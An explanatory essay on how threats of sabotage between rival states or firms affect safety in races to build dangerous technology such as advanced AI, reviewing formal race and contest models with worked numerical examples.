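# How the threat of sabotage affects safety in races for risky technology

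## What the question is and the terms it needs

A technology race is a competition in which the first to build a technology gains much more than the others. Economists have modelled such races since the 1970s, mainly as races for patents, in which a loser forfeits little more than the money it spent. Some technologies can also fail in ways that hurt people who had no part in building them. A project that tests less finishes sooner, which gives its rivals a reason to test less too, and the winner may end up with something nobody has checked properly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically, with teams competing to build the first true AI. The teams can affect the result only by choosing how careful to be.

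Real rivals can also disrupt one another. It is not obvious whether that possibility makes the winning technology safer or more dangerous, or whether it makes the winner harder to predict. The problem is old for weapons programmes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival's decisive advantage. The problem now comes up for AI partly because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, a claim they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

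### How a threatened project can respond

Suppose two projects, North and South, are building the same dangerous technology, and North's leaders learn that South may be able to disable North's main facility for a year.

North can respond to the threat of sabotage by finishing sooner, because South can attack only while North still has unfinished work to disrupt. Cutting tests is an obvious way to save months. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks), uses the term "alignment tax" for the progress a developer gives up when it tests whether a system behaves as intended.

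They can spend money on hardening, which means making the project more difficult to disrupt, for example by improving computer security, spreading work over several sites or building underground. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of arguments about sabotage between the United States and China, observes that defending AI data centres would take a lot of time, effort and money, and might let the rival catch up. Hardening therefore affects safety indirectly. It may take money from testing, and a smaller lead leaves less time for care, though a team that feels secure also has one less reason to hurry. Hardening may also change how a rival attacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they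 consider dangerously unstable.

Or they can slow down, so that South sees no need to attack. Delaney raises the possibility that the United States might do best not to race, or at least not visibly, if its government thought an attack very likely and expected to back down after it. Hiding a project's pace may prevent an attack just as effectively as slowing down, but it adds nothing to testing.

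Projects can combine these responses. An underground site both resists attack and conceals progress. North might also go slowly for a year while it digs the site, then race inside it.

### The vocabulary of races and sabotage

The basic structure of a race is easiest to see in a laboratory game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives AI language models a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between a safe step, which adds 1.0 to their progress, and an unsafe step, which adds 1.5. The company with more progress at the end wins a prize of 100, but unsafe steps bring a risk of losing everything. The company that is ahead is the leader, the other is the laggard, and the difference in their progress is the gap.

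Safety is the probability that the winning project's technology causes no disaster. Armstrong and colleagues write it as a number *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The probability of disaster is then 1 − *s*, so a winner with safety 0.9 has a one-in-ten chance of causing one.

A disaster is a failure of the technology that harms every competitor, including those that did not build it. An engineered virus that escapes from one laboratory and infects people everywhere is a disaster in this sense, but a fire that destroys only one laboratory is not. The winner's precautions therefore affect the losers too, although the losers cannot choose them.

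A team's enmity, *e*, is how much it minds losing to a rival. Armstrong and colleagues give a team a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins. At *e* = 0.3, a rival's safe success is worth 0.7 to it, and at *e* = 1, that success is as bad as a disaster. They note that enmity can exceed 1, for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but they leave this case out of the model.

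An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two equally fast companies both skip the last month of testing. If either would lose the race by restoring that month, and considers losing worse than the extra danger, then skipping is an equilibrium, even if both companies would prefer that both test. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time. In an equilibrium of its model, neither firm can gain by departing from its plan while the other keeps to its own, whatever the two have done up to that point.

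A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the example of a 1 percent monthly hazard of catastrophe. Over a year, the monthly rates add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − *e*^(−0.12), or about 11 percent, where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718 and not the symbol for enmity. The probability is a little under 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen only once. Attacks have their own hazard rate, and a project can face a high hazard of attack and a low hazard of disaster, or the reverse.

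Sabotage is a deliberate act that sets back a rival's project without advancing one's own. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics literature, contrasts it with effort, which raises a competitor's own performance. In one of its examples, from the 1890s, the owner of the National Cash Register Company paid men to follow rival salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers out of their orders. The survey also distinguishes sabotage from punishment, risk taking and cheating. Punishment usually responds to a broken norm, often with no material gain in view, and risk taking does not require a victim. Cheating distorts the cheat's own performance, though it can also be sabotage when it illegally damages an opponent. The distinction between sabotage and risk taking matters most for dangerous technology, because a company that drops its tests endangers everybody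 but leaves its rivals' projects intact. Theft is harder to classify. The survey includes the Watergate burglary among its examples, but a state that steals a rival's designs advances its own project, so under the narrower definition above the theft is espionage rather than sabotage.

### Conditional and unconditional sabotage

North's best response depends on whether its own behavior affects the risk of sabotage. Sabotage is unconditional if North faces the same risk however carefully it works, and conditional if the risk falls when North is visibly slower or safer.

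Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose the hazard of attack is 3 percent a month whatever North does. North then faces a 51 percent chance of attack before it finishes on a two-year schedule and a 30 percent chance on a one-year schedule, so hurrying protects it. Now suppose South attacks at 3 percent a month if North is on the one-year schedule, but at only 0.5 percent a month if North is clearly on the two-year one. The chance of attack is still 30 percent on the fast schedule but falls to 11 percent on the slow one, so going slowly protects North.

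"Slower" and "safer" are different conditions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists two motives for sabotaging a foreign AI project. A state may fear that its rival will gain a strategic advantage, or that the rival will build a system nobody can control. More testing might reassure a state that fears an uncontrollable system, but it does little for one that fears falling behind. That state wants the gap to stop growing and may even prefer that its rival's technology fail to work.

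North must also be able to recognise a condition, and South must be able to check whether it has been met. Barnett and Scher say that deterrence needs red lines that states can monitor and have clearly communicated to each other. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that AI development offers such red lines, because it proceeds in small steps and has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. If North cannot tell which step will provoke South, or concludes that South will strike regardless, it will behave as if sabotage were unconditional, whatever South intended.

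A threat of sabotage also differs from an attack that has happened. A threat works only through expectations, and it may keep working for years without any attack. Barnett and Scher think that the threat alone could be enough to keep AI progress slow. An attack changes North's actual position. North loses equipment or months of work, its lead shrinks, and it learns something about what South can do and is willing to do. A threat and an attack can have opposite effects, because a project that has just lost its lead has a new reason to hurry that a leader facing only a threat does not. An attack that nobody foresaw also cannot explain any precaution that North took or skipped beforehand.

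### Three measures of safety

People who say that sabotage makes a race "safer" may mean that the winner is safer, that a disaster caused by any project is less likely, or that projects spend more on safety. These can change independently.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the winner's safety determines the chance of disaster, because every race ends with a winner and only the winner's technology can fail. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on that model, therefore computes expected safety as one minus the disaster risk, averaged over the capabilities that the firms might have. Sabotage can change this relationship by leaving the race unfinished. Suppose that without sabotage some project is sure to finish within ten years, with safety 0.9, so the chance of a disaster in that period is 10 percent. Suppose that sabotage reduces the chance that anyone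 finishes in that period to 0.4, and reduces the winner's safety to 0.8. The chance of a disaster is then 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percent. Sabotage has made a disaster within ten years less likely even though it lowered the winner's safety. Over a longer period the comparison might reverse, because a delayed project may still finish after year ten.

The winner's safety also doesn't determine the overall risk of disaster when losers can cause disasters too. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any AI company destroys what every company stood to gain. If three companies each run an independent 10 percent risk, the winner's safety is 0.9, but the chance that at least one company causes a disaster is about 27 percent.

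Safety spending is an input that is only loosely linked to either probability. Gan assumes that a company which quadruples the share of its computing power devoted to safety research, from 5 to 20 percent, learns about safety one and a half times as fast. The company might cancel that gain by developing more quickly. Fudenberg and Koh leave out safety spending. In their model, a threshold of safe capability rises at a fixed rate, the hazard depends on how far the more capable firm has gone above it, and a firm reduces the danger by waiting. Hardening can also make budgets misleading. A fence around a laboratory protects the project from its rivals and may appear in the accounts as security or even as safety, but it doesn't make the technology inside less dangerous.

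### What each kind of evidence can show

A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions. It can show that a threat of sabotage could make a project hurry, and under what conditions the project would slow down instead, but not how often those conditions hold. A worked calculation puts numbers into a model to find the size of an effect as well as its direction, and the result is only as good as the inputs. Gan states that the paper's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of any company's capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe.

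In an experiment, the researcher sets the rules of a game, changes one of them, and observes how players' actual choices change. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for instance, relates each participant's safe or unsafe choice to that person's position in the race and to what both players did the round before. No observer of real laboratories could record these things so completely. The stakes in experiments are small, though, and the danger may not be the kind being studied. In the game described above, an unlucky company loses its own payoff and its rival loses nothing, which is a private loss rather than a disaster in the sense defined here.

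In sport, people with a lot to win sabotage their rivals in front of officials who record the fouls. Chowdhury and Gürtler explain that these records are valuable because sabotage is rarely recorded, and in 2015 there were hardly any field studies of it outside sport. The data are evidence about who attacks whom and how the victims respond, but they bear on safety only by analogy, because nothing in a football match corresponds to a catastrophe that ruins both teams.

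Case histories come closest to the real stakes. Barnett and Scher mention Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear weapons project in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These histories can show what a government did after an attack, and sometimes why. But there are few of them, much of the record is probably still classified, and nobody can observe how the same programme would have gone without the sabotage.

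Most of the writing about AI itself is argument about events that have not happened, and Barnett and Scher called thinking about a world held back by threats of sabotage "nascent". Such arguments can show which facts would decide the matter, such as how much rivals can see of each other's projects. Delaney also gives a probability for each step of the case for MAIM, but these are one analyst's judgements, and there is no series of past cases to check them against.

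## What sets safety in race models without sabotage

Sabotage can make a race safer or more dangerous only by changing something that competitors already respond to, such as how far ahead the leader is or how much money it has for testing. Several models of races for dangerous technology leave out sabotage, and they differ on what competitors respond to. In an early, simple model by Armstrong and colleagues, competitors respond mainly to the gap between the two best teams.

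### Capability, safety and the score

Each team starts with a capability, which measures how fast it could build the technology if it took no precautions. Capability reflects talent, money and other resources, and the team cannot change it during the race. The team then chooses its level of safety.

Precautions slow a team down, so Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability to get the team's score. The team with the highest score builds the technology first. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3 and loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5.

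Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a loser, where *e* is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The winner's expected payoff therefore equals its safety, and a loser's equals (1 − *e*) times the winner's safety.

A team that cuts its safety is more likely to win, but the added danger makes winning worth less. The loser bears that danger too, so if *e* is below 1, a team would rather lose to a careful rival than to a careless one.

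### Why the leader's safety is the gap divided by enmity

Suppose two teams are racing and each knows both teams' capabilities. The leader chooses a safety level, *s*, and the laggard decides whether to let the leader win.

If the laggard accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*. To win, it must raise its score above the leader's by cutting safety. Because it starts behind by the gap, its safety must be lower than the leader's by slightly more than the gap, so its expected payoff from winning is just under *s* − gap.

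The laggard is indifferent between the two when

(1 − *e*) × *s* = *s* − gap,

which simplifies to *e* × *s* = gap, or *s* = gap / *e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the laggard doesn't gain by overtaking it, because any lower level would add danger unnecessarily. That level is min(1, gap / *e*), since safety cannot exceed 1.

If the gap is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. The laggard's expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if it accepts defeat. To win, it would have to cut its safety to just under 0.1, which would make its expected payoff just under 0.1, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

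If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the laggard could win with a safety of just under 0.3, while losing would give it a payoff of only 0.14. The laggard would therefore overtake the leader, and the winning technology would have about a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. In this model, a leader that adds precautions on its own can make the outcome worse.

The laggard's own safety must be about 0.1 in this equilibrium to stop the leader from being more careful. If the laggard is more reckless, the leader has to cut its safety further, down to 0.4 if the laggard takes no precautions. These outcomes are also equilibria if the leader wins ties, because a team that loses anyway is not hurt by its own recklessness. But such a laggard would be worse off if it happened to win. Armstrong and colleagues use the safest of these equilibria, which gives the formula.

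The formula depends on the gap in capability between the teams, not on how capable they are. Two excellent teams that are 0.1 apart are as dangerous as two poor teams with the same gap. At an enmity of 0.8, a gap of 0.2 gives a safety of 0.25, and a gap of 0.8 or more gives full safety. The more capable team always wins, so when both capabilities are known, the only uncertainty is whether the winner's technology works.

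Lower enmity helps as much as a wider gap. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack apply the formula to an agreement under which firms promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose each firm pledges half and regards a donation to good causes as 20 percent as bad as a disaster. A safe success is then worth 0.9 to the winner and 0.5 to the loser, instead of 1 and 0.2. This affects the firms' choices in the same way as cutting enmity from 0.8 to about 0.44. With a gap of 0.4, the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

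### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. They assume each capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely. A high maximum means skill matters more than corner-cutting.

With a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 0.8, their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams and for five:

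| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 75% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 59% | 79% |

Teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, because cutting safety is then less rewarding. They cannot tell whether a small cut will change the winner. In the two-team example, cutting safety by 0.01 raises such a team's chance of winning by only about 0.01. By contrast, a team that knows everybody's capability can work out exactly how large a cut would put it in the lead.

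Extra teams make the race more dangerous in every row of this example. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

In this model, sabotage would mainly change the capability gap between teams, because an attack lowers the victim's capability. It could also change what the teams know, since a state preparing an attack may learn how far its rival has progressed.

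The model is heavily simplified. Teams choose their level of safety once, and they can't respond to a rival slowing down or wait for safety research to improve. Each unit of safety also reduces a team's speed by one unit, whatever its budget.

### A budget for speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

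Their main result is that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. The technology then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a reason to expect this. A firm's own precautions matter only if it wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals, but speed helps it against all of them.

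Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm that reaches the technology expects to gain from doing so only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, reaching the technology has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. A catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win, Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school.

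Whether extra resources make the race safer depends on the same critical number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the technology's arrival. With fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because firms put more into safety as well as speed, but with more firms it makes a catastrophe more likely. Dziuda therefore doubts that taxing or restricting computing power is always the right policy, and suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

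Sabotage would change firms' resources here, since an attack destroys some and hardening uses up others. The result applies when every firm's budget changes, but an attack hits one firm and leaves its rival's budget unchanged. The result therefore doesn't establish that sabotage is harmful when there are few firms and helpful when there are many.

In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But a firm that could secretly speed up again later would have trouble convincing anyone.

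### Racing or pausing while safety research advances

Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when firms can watch each other and change course. They wrote their paper after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. They ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while the threshold of safe capability rises at a fixed speed below 1. There is no danger until the more capable firm goes above the threshold. While it is above, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that pauses too late stays in danger until the threshold catches up.

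A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh use one number for each effect. In one of their examples, a gain of 0.01 in a firm's own capability raises its profit by about 2 percent, and the same gain by its rival lowers it by about 1 percent. The threshold rises at a speed of 0.5.

Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold. They can pace, which means advancing at 0.5 along with the threshold, or they can race at 1. Racing adds 0.5 to a firm's speed. If both firms race, this raises the growth rate of each firm's profits by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If only one firm changes its speed, its own growth rate changes by 0.5 × 2 = 1. These two numbers are the cutoffs for the hazard:

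- Below 0.5, racing is worthwhile even if the rival races too. Pacing forever from the threshold is not an equilibrium outcome of the kind they mainly study, in which firms respond only to the current position.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race as well.
- Above 1, it pays to slow down at least briefly even against a rival that never does. Pacing is still an equilibrium, and racing everywhere no longer is.

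This comparison uses what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing as attractive as the true hazard does. They replace the true hazard because it may rise as racing firms get further above the threshold.

The middle range is the most interesting for sabotage because the outcome there depends on expectations and on the gap. In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is at the threshold with a gap of 0.1. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader for each unit of its current profit flow. The leader can instead pace while the laggard catches up. Waiting is worth 0.340 if the laggard then keeps racing and the leader joins it, but 0.370, by the formulas, if both firms pace from then on. So the leader waits if it expects the laggard to pace once they are level.

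If the gap widens to 0.5, the laggard needs five times as long to catch up, and the leader has to give up a much larger lead. Waiting is then worth about 0.337 even if the laggard paces afterwards, so the leader races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a wider gap makes the leader more careful.

Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain. But in the version of the model where the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can advance, because good safety research alone doesn't give a firm reason to expect its rival to slow down.

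Pacing also requires firms to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that develop new systems privately and reveal them only after a fixed delay. A firm can then secretly race and build a lead before its rival knows, and it keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing in response. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. For the same numbers, with a constant hazard of 0.9 anywhere above the threshold, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about 0.6 units of time, in which a firm could secretly gain a lead of about 0.3.

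In this model, sabotage could reduce how fast a firm can develop or change what its rival can observe. A project that hides its work to avoid attack also hides it from a competitor that would be willing to pace if it could check. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in AI companies could shorten the delay, but a company that fears sabotage has a reason to keep outsiders away.

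### When a laggard gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe consider states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they have learned how to make it less dangerous. They ask when a state deploys too early.

In some race models without sabotage, whether a gap between the leader and the laggard lowers the shared risk depends on enmity and on the size of the gap. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky version of the technology unless it catches up with the leader, so the shared risk is lower while the gap lasts. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close to the leader is willing to cut corners and gamble, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up.

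A state that is far behind in the race would probably lose even if it took every risk, so it has little reason to take any. A state that has drawn level has a fair chance of winning without taking risks. A state that is somewhat behind can win only by taking a risk that its rival does not need to take, and whether it does so depends on how much it minds losing.

The same increase in the gap between two states can have opposite effects. It may lead a state to gamble if it moves that state from level to slightly behind, but to give up if it moves it from slightly behind to far behind. Sabotage would change when the laggard catches up with the leader, so attacking a hostile laggard that was about to draw level could keep it slightly behind, where it is most tempted to gamble.

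Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that making a technology safer can backfire. If neither state is yet willing to deploy the riskiest version, making it safer may persuade one of them to deploy it. The risk from this extra deployment offsets some of the safety benefit and sometimes outweighs it, as can happen when drivers with better brakes drive faster.

### A disaster cost that cancels out

In all these models, fear of disaster can restrain the competitors somewhat. David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of a shared disaster may not restrain them at all. His model is a preemption game in which two players decide when to deploy, and each worries that the other will deploy first.

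Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first player to deploy wins 100 if the technology works, and the other gets nothing. Deployment has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster in which each player loses 1,000. If North deploys, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230. If it waits and South deploys, its expected payoff is −0.3 × 1,000 = −300. North expects to lose either way, but it expects to lose 70 less by deploying.

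If the disaster were ten times worse, North's expected payoff would be −2,930 if it deploys and −3,000 if it waits. The difference would still be 70, because the expected loss from disaster is the same either way and only the prize affects the choice.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite a negative expected value. The region grows as the disaster gets worse. For deployment to be worthwhile in itself, the prize would have to be about 429 if the disaster causes a loss of 1,000, and about 4,286 if it causes a loss of 10,000. North deploys for a prize of 100 in both cases. Tan concludes that smaller accidents along the way would not stop a race either, because they don't change the prize.

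The argument is valid, but it relies on the strong assumption that North faces the same chance of disaster whether it deploys or waits. Suppose instead that South, if left alone, would test for longer and deploy with a 20 percent chance of disaster. The size of the disaster then matters again. North now expects −200 from waiting and −230 from deploying, so it waits. If the loss from a disaster is only 100, North expects −20 from waiting and 40 from deploying, so it deploys.

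This assumption does not hold in the other models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a laggard that overtakes makes the outcome more dangerous than if it had accepted defeat. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader lowers the hazard by waiting, because the hazard depends on the most capable firm. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is the closest to Tan's, because its firms also race for something with a negative expected value when they expect others to race anyway.

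Tan discusses a game by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which a large enough disaster leads two players to cooperate. He says their game describes the period before a race starts, when each player can still choose whether to begin. In his own model, the race is under way and each player assumes the other will accelerate. The two models therefore differ largely in whether one side's restraint can still change what the other side does.

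Tan's two remedies work because each makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying. Liability that falls only on the player that deploys makes deploying worse without making waiting worse, while sharing the prize makes waiting better. In his model, liability removes the suicide region when it reaches twice the cost of the disaster to one player, which is the total cost to both. He accepts that nobody could collect such a payment after an existential disaster, but argues that the prospect of liability would still deter deployment.

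In this model, sabotage would change when the rival deploys. If North could delay South's deployment, waiting would no longer mean immediate defeat and the same chance of disaster as deploying. The expected harm from disaster would then differ between waiting and deploying, so the size of the disaster could affect North's decision.

### Whether a close race is more dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is most dangerous when the teams are close and know each other's capability. If there is any enmity between them, the leader's safety falls to zero as the capability gap does. This happens because the model assumes that teams choose their safety levels only once and that the highest score always wins. A team just behind can take the lead by cutting safety slightly, and neither team can respond to the other's restraint.

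In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, states can wait, which changes the result for very hostile states. A laggard that catches up can compete without gambling, so a level race is safer than one in which the laggard is slightly behind. For moderately hostile states, catching up increases the risk, as Armstrong and colleagues also found.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other indefinitely. When the hazard is moderate, a narrow gap between firms improves safety because they can soon draw level and begin to pace themselves. This works only if they can see each other's progress and expect restraint to continue. When the hazard is low, firms that are level race just as a leader would.

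*The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether the rivals can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' main results are about the number of firms, and Tan's argument is about two players in the same position, so neither settles whether a narrower gap between competitors is more dangerous.

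These answers may apply to different parts of one race. For most of the race, competitors can release systems, watch each other and adjust, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. Near the end, there may be a single decisive deployment and no time to respond to a rival's move, which is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Tan makes a similar point about verification, which he thinks would slow a race during development but leave it unstable when one side could break out and finish. A narrow gap between rivals could therefore help them restrain each other for years, then become dangerous in the last few months.

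## What sabotage does in contest models without catastrophe risk

Economists began to model sabotage in the 1980s, mostly to explain why employees competing for a promotion undermine each other. Chowdhury and Gürtler credit Dye (1984) and Lazear (1989) with the first models. The loser of such a contest misses a bonus or a better job, and no player can cause a disaster. The models are still relevant to dangerous races because they predict how much rivals sabotage each other, whom they target, and how much productive work they do.

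### Effort, sabotage and the chance of winning

In this literature, a contest is a competition in which players spend resources that they cannot recover in order to win a prize. Each player chooses how much productive effort and how much sabotage to undertake. In Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey, a player's expected payoff is

value of losing + *p* × *V* − cost,

where *V* is how much more winning is worth than losing, and *p* is the player's chance of winning. That chance rises with the player's own effort and sabotage, and falls with its rivals'. The players' chances add up to 1, so a player gains from harming a rival even if its own performance stays the same. The cost of sabotage includes hiding it and any punishment for it.

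A player adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it gains, and the same goes for sabotage. A player that does some of both therefore satisfies two first-order conditions:

- (rise in *p* from one more unit of effort) × *V* = cost of that unit
- (rise in *p* from one more unit of sabotage) × *V* = cost of that unit

If even the first unit of sabotage costs more than it gains, the player does none.

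### A symmetric example with two players

Suppose, using invented numbers, that North and South are in a contest where winning is worth 1,000 more than losing. Each side's performance is its own effort minus 1.2 times its rival's sabotage. If their performances are equal, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and each unit of advantage adds one percentage point to a side's chance. A unit of effort is then worth 10 to either side, and a unit of sabotage is worth 12.

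A player exerts effort *x* and sabotage *d*. The player's cost is half the square of this total activity, (*x* + *d*)² / 2, so one more unit of either adds about *x* + *d*. Concealing the sabotage costs a further *d*² / 4, so one more unit of sabotage adds about 0.5 × *d* on top of that.

If sabotage is impossible, each side chooses an effort of 10. If it is possible, the two conditions are

*x* + *d* = 10 for effort, and

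*x* + *d* + 0.5 × *d* = 12 for sabotage.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.5 × *d* = 2, so sabotage is 4 and effort is 6. Effort has fallen by 40 percent, but performance has fallen further, from 10 to 6 − 1.2 × 4 = 1.2, because sabotage also destroys some of what the remaining effort produces.

Each side still has an even chance of winning, but its expected gain from the contest has fallen from 450 to 446. Even so, neither side can do better by giving up sabotage while the other continues. If North went back to an effort of 10 and no sabotage, South would have a small advantage and North's expected gain would fall to 442.

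Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests: An Overview*, solves a similar case in which sabotage is as effective and as costly as effort. Effort and sabotage then add up to what effort would have been without sabotage, so each unit of sabotage displaces one unit of effort. The model fixes only this total, so if the total is 10, an effort of 6 and sabotage of 4 is an equilibrium, and so is an effort of 9 and sabotage of 1.

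### When productive effort falls

In the example, effort falls because work and sabotage use the same resources. If they used separate resources, effort would stay at 10, although sabotage would still damage performance. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) studies a model with separate costs for work and sabotage, in which a player's productive effort does not depend on its cost of sabotaging others. A country where an intelligence service does the sabotage and a company does the research may be closer to this case than to an office where one employee does both.

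Effort can also fall because sabotage makes it less rewarding. In a 2012 model that Amegashie describes, two players first spend money to make each other's work more expensive, and then compete. Suppose a player's chance of winning is its share of total effort, effort normally costs 1 per unit, and raising a rival's unit cost by 1 costs 25. With a prize of 100, neither player sabotages and each chooses an effort of 25. With a prize of 200, each doubles the other's costs, and effort stays at 25 instead of the 50 it would be without sabotage. With a prize of 400, each quadruples the other's costs, and effort is still 25 instead of 100. Raising the prize above 100 increases sabotage but not effort.

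In most of the other models, which are less extreme, effort and sabotage both rise with the prize. Lazear proposed narrowing the gap between what winners and losers receive, which reduces sabotage but also gives people less reason to work. The profit-sharing pledge that Bova, Müller and Harack studied would narrow the same gap, so in these models it would discourage attacks as well.

The timing of sabotage can reverse its effect on effort. Extra effort matters most when rivals are close, because a little more may decide the result. If the player who is behind sabotages the leader before the main work begins, the contest becomes closer and both players may work harder. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Kräkel (2005) in which a player may avoid sabotage, or even help its opponent, to prevent a close contest that would demand more effort from both.

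Competition between teams produces another exception. In the model of *Sabotage in Team Contests*, some team members free-ride on others' work when sabotage is impossible, but not when it is possible. The possibility of sabotage also does not discourage every player. The survey's finding that sabotage lowers productive effort therefore holds in many of these models, but not all.

### Why rivals attack the ablest player

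When a contest has at least three players, a saboteur must choose a victim. Chowdhury and Gürtler compare this choice to a three-person duel, in which the best shooter may not be the most likely to survive, because the other two shoot at that person first.

Münster explains why this also holds for sabotage. Suppose a weak player faces one strong rival and one weak rival. Harming the weak rival helps only if the saboteur also beats the strong one, which is unlikely. Harming the strong rival helps only if the saboteur also beats the weak one, which is more likely, so a unit of damage to the strong rival adds more to the saboteur's chance of winning.

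Münster's formulas show how much this can cost the leader. Suppose that two weaker players face a leader, and that any given amount of work or sabotage costs them 1.6 times as much as it costs the leader. When all three perform equally, one more unit of effort is worth 16 to a player. One more unit of sabotage is worth only 8, because it helps against one rival and effort helps against both. If luck matters enough for the formulas to apply, they give this equilibrium:

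| | Leader | Each weaker player |
|---|---|---|
| Productive effort | 16 | 10 |
| Sabotage against others | 4 against each rival | 5, all against the leader |
| Sabotage suffered | 10 | 4 |
| Expected performance | 6 | 6 |
| Total cost | 160 | 100 |

The leader does 6 more units of work than either rival, but all three have a one-in-three chance of winning. If the leader's chance were any higher, a weaker player that was also sabotaging the other weaker player could gain by moving some of that sabotage to the leader, at no extra cost. Once both weaker players direct all their sabotage at the leader, they have none left to move. With one leader and two weaker players, 1.6 is the largest difference in costs that sabotage can cancel completely. If the difference is larger, the leader keeps part of its advantage.

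Complete equality depends on several assumptions, including that each unit of sabotage does the same damage however many attacks the victim has already suffered, and that a saboteur can switch victims without extra effort. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, assumes instead that repeated attacks on one victim do less and less damage, and that some players are better saboteurs than others. More able players still face more attacks in that model, but, as Münster notes, they don't necessarily have better chances of winning. For example, an excellent engineer may lose a promotion to a less able colleague who is better at sabotage.

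Sabotage can also drive the most able player out of the contest. In the example above, the leader spends 160 to get the same chance of winning that each rival gets for 100. It would leave the contest to the weaker players if it could earn more by doing something else than it expects to gain by competing. Münster finds that in some cases only the least able players want to take part.

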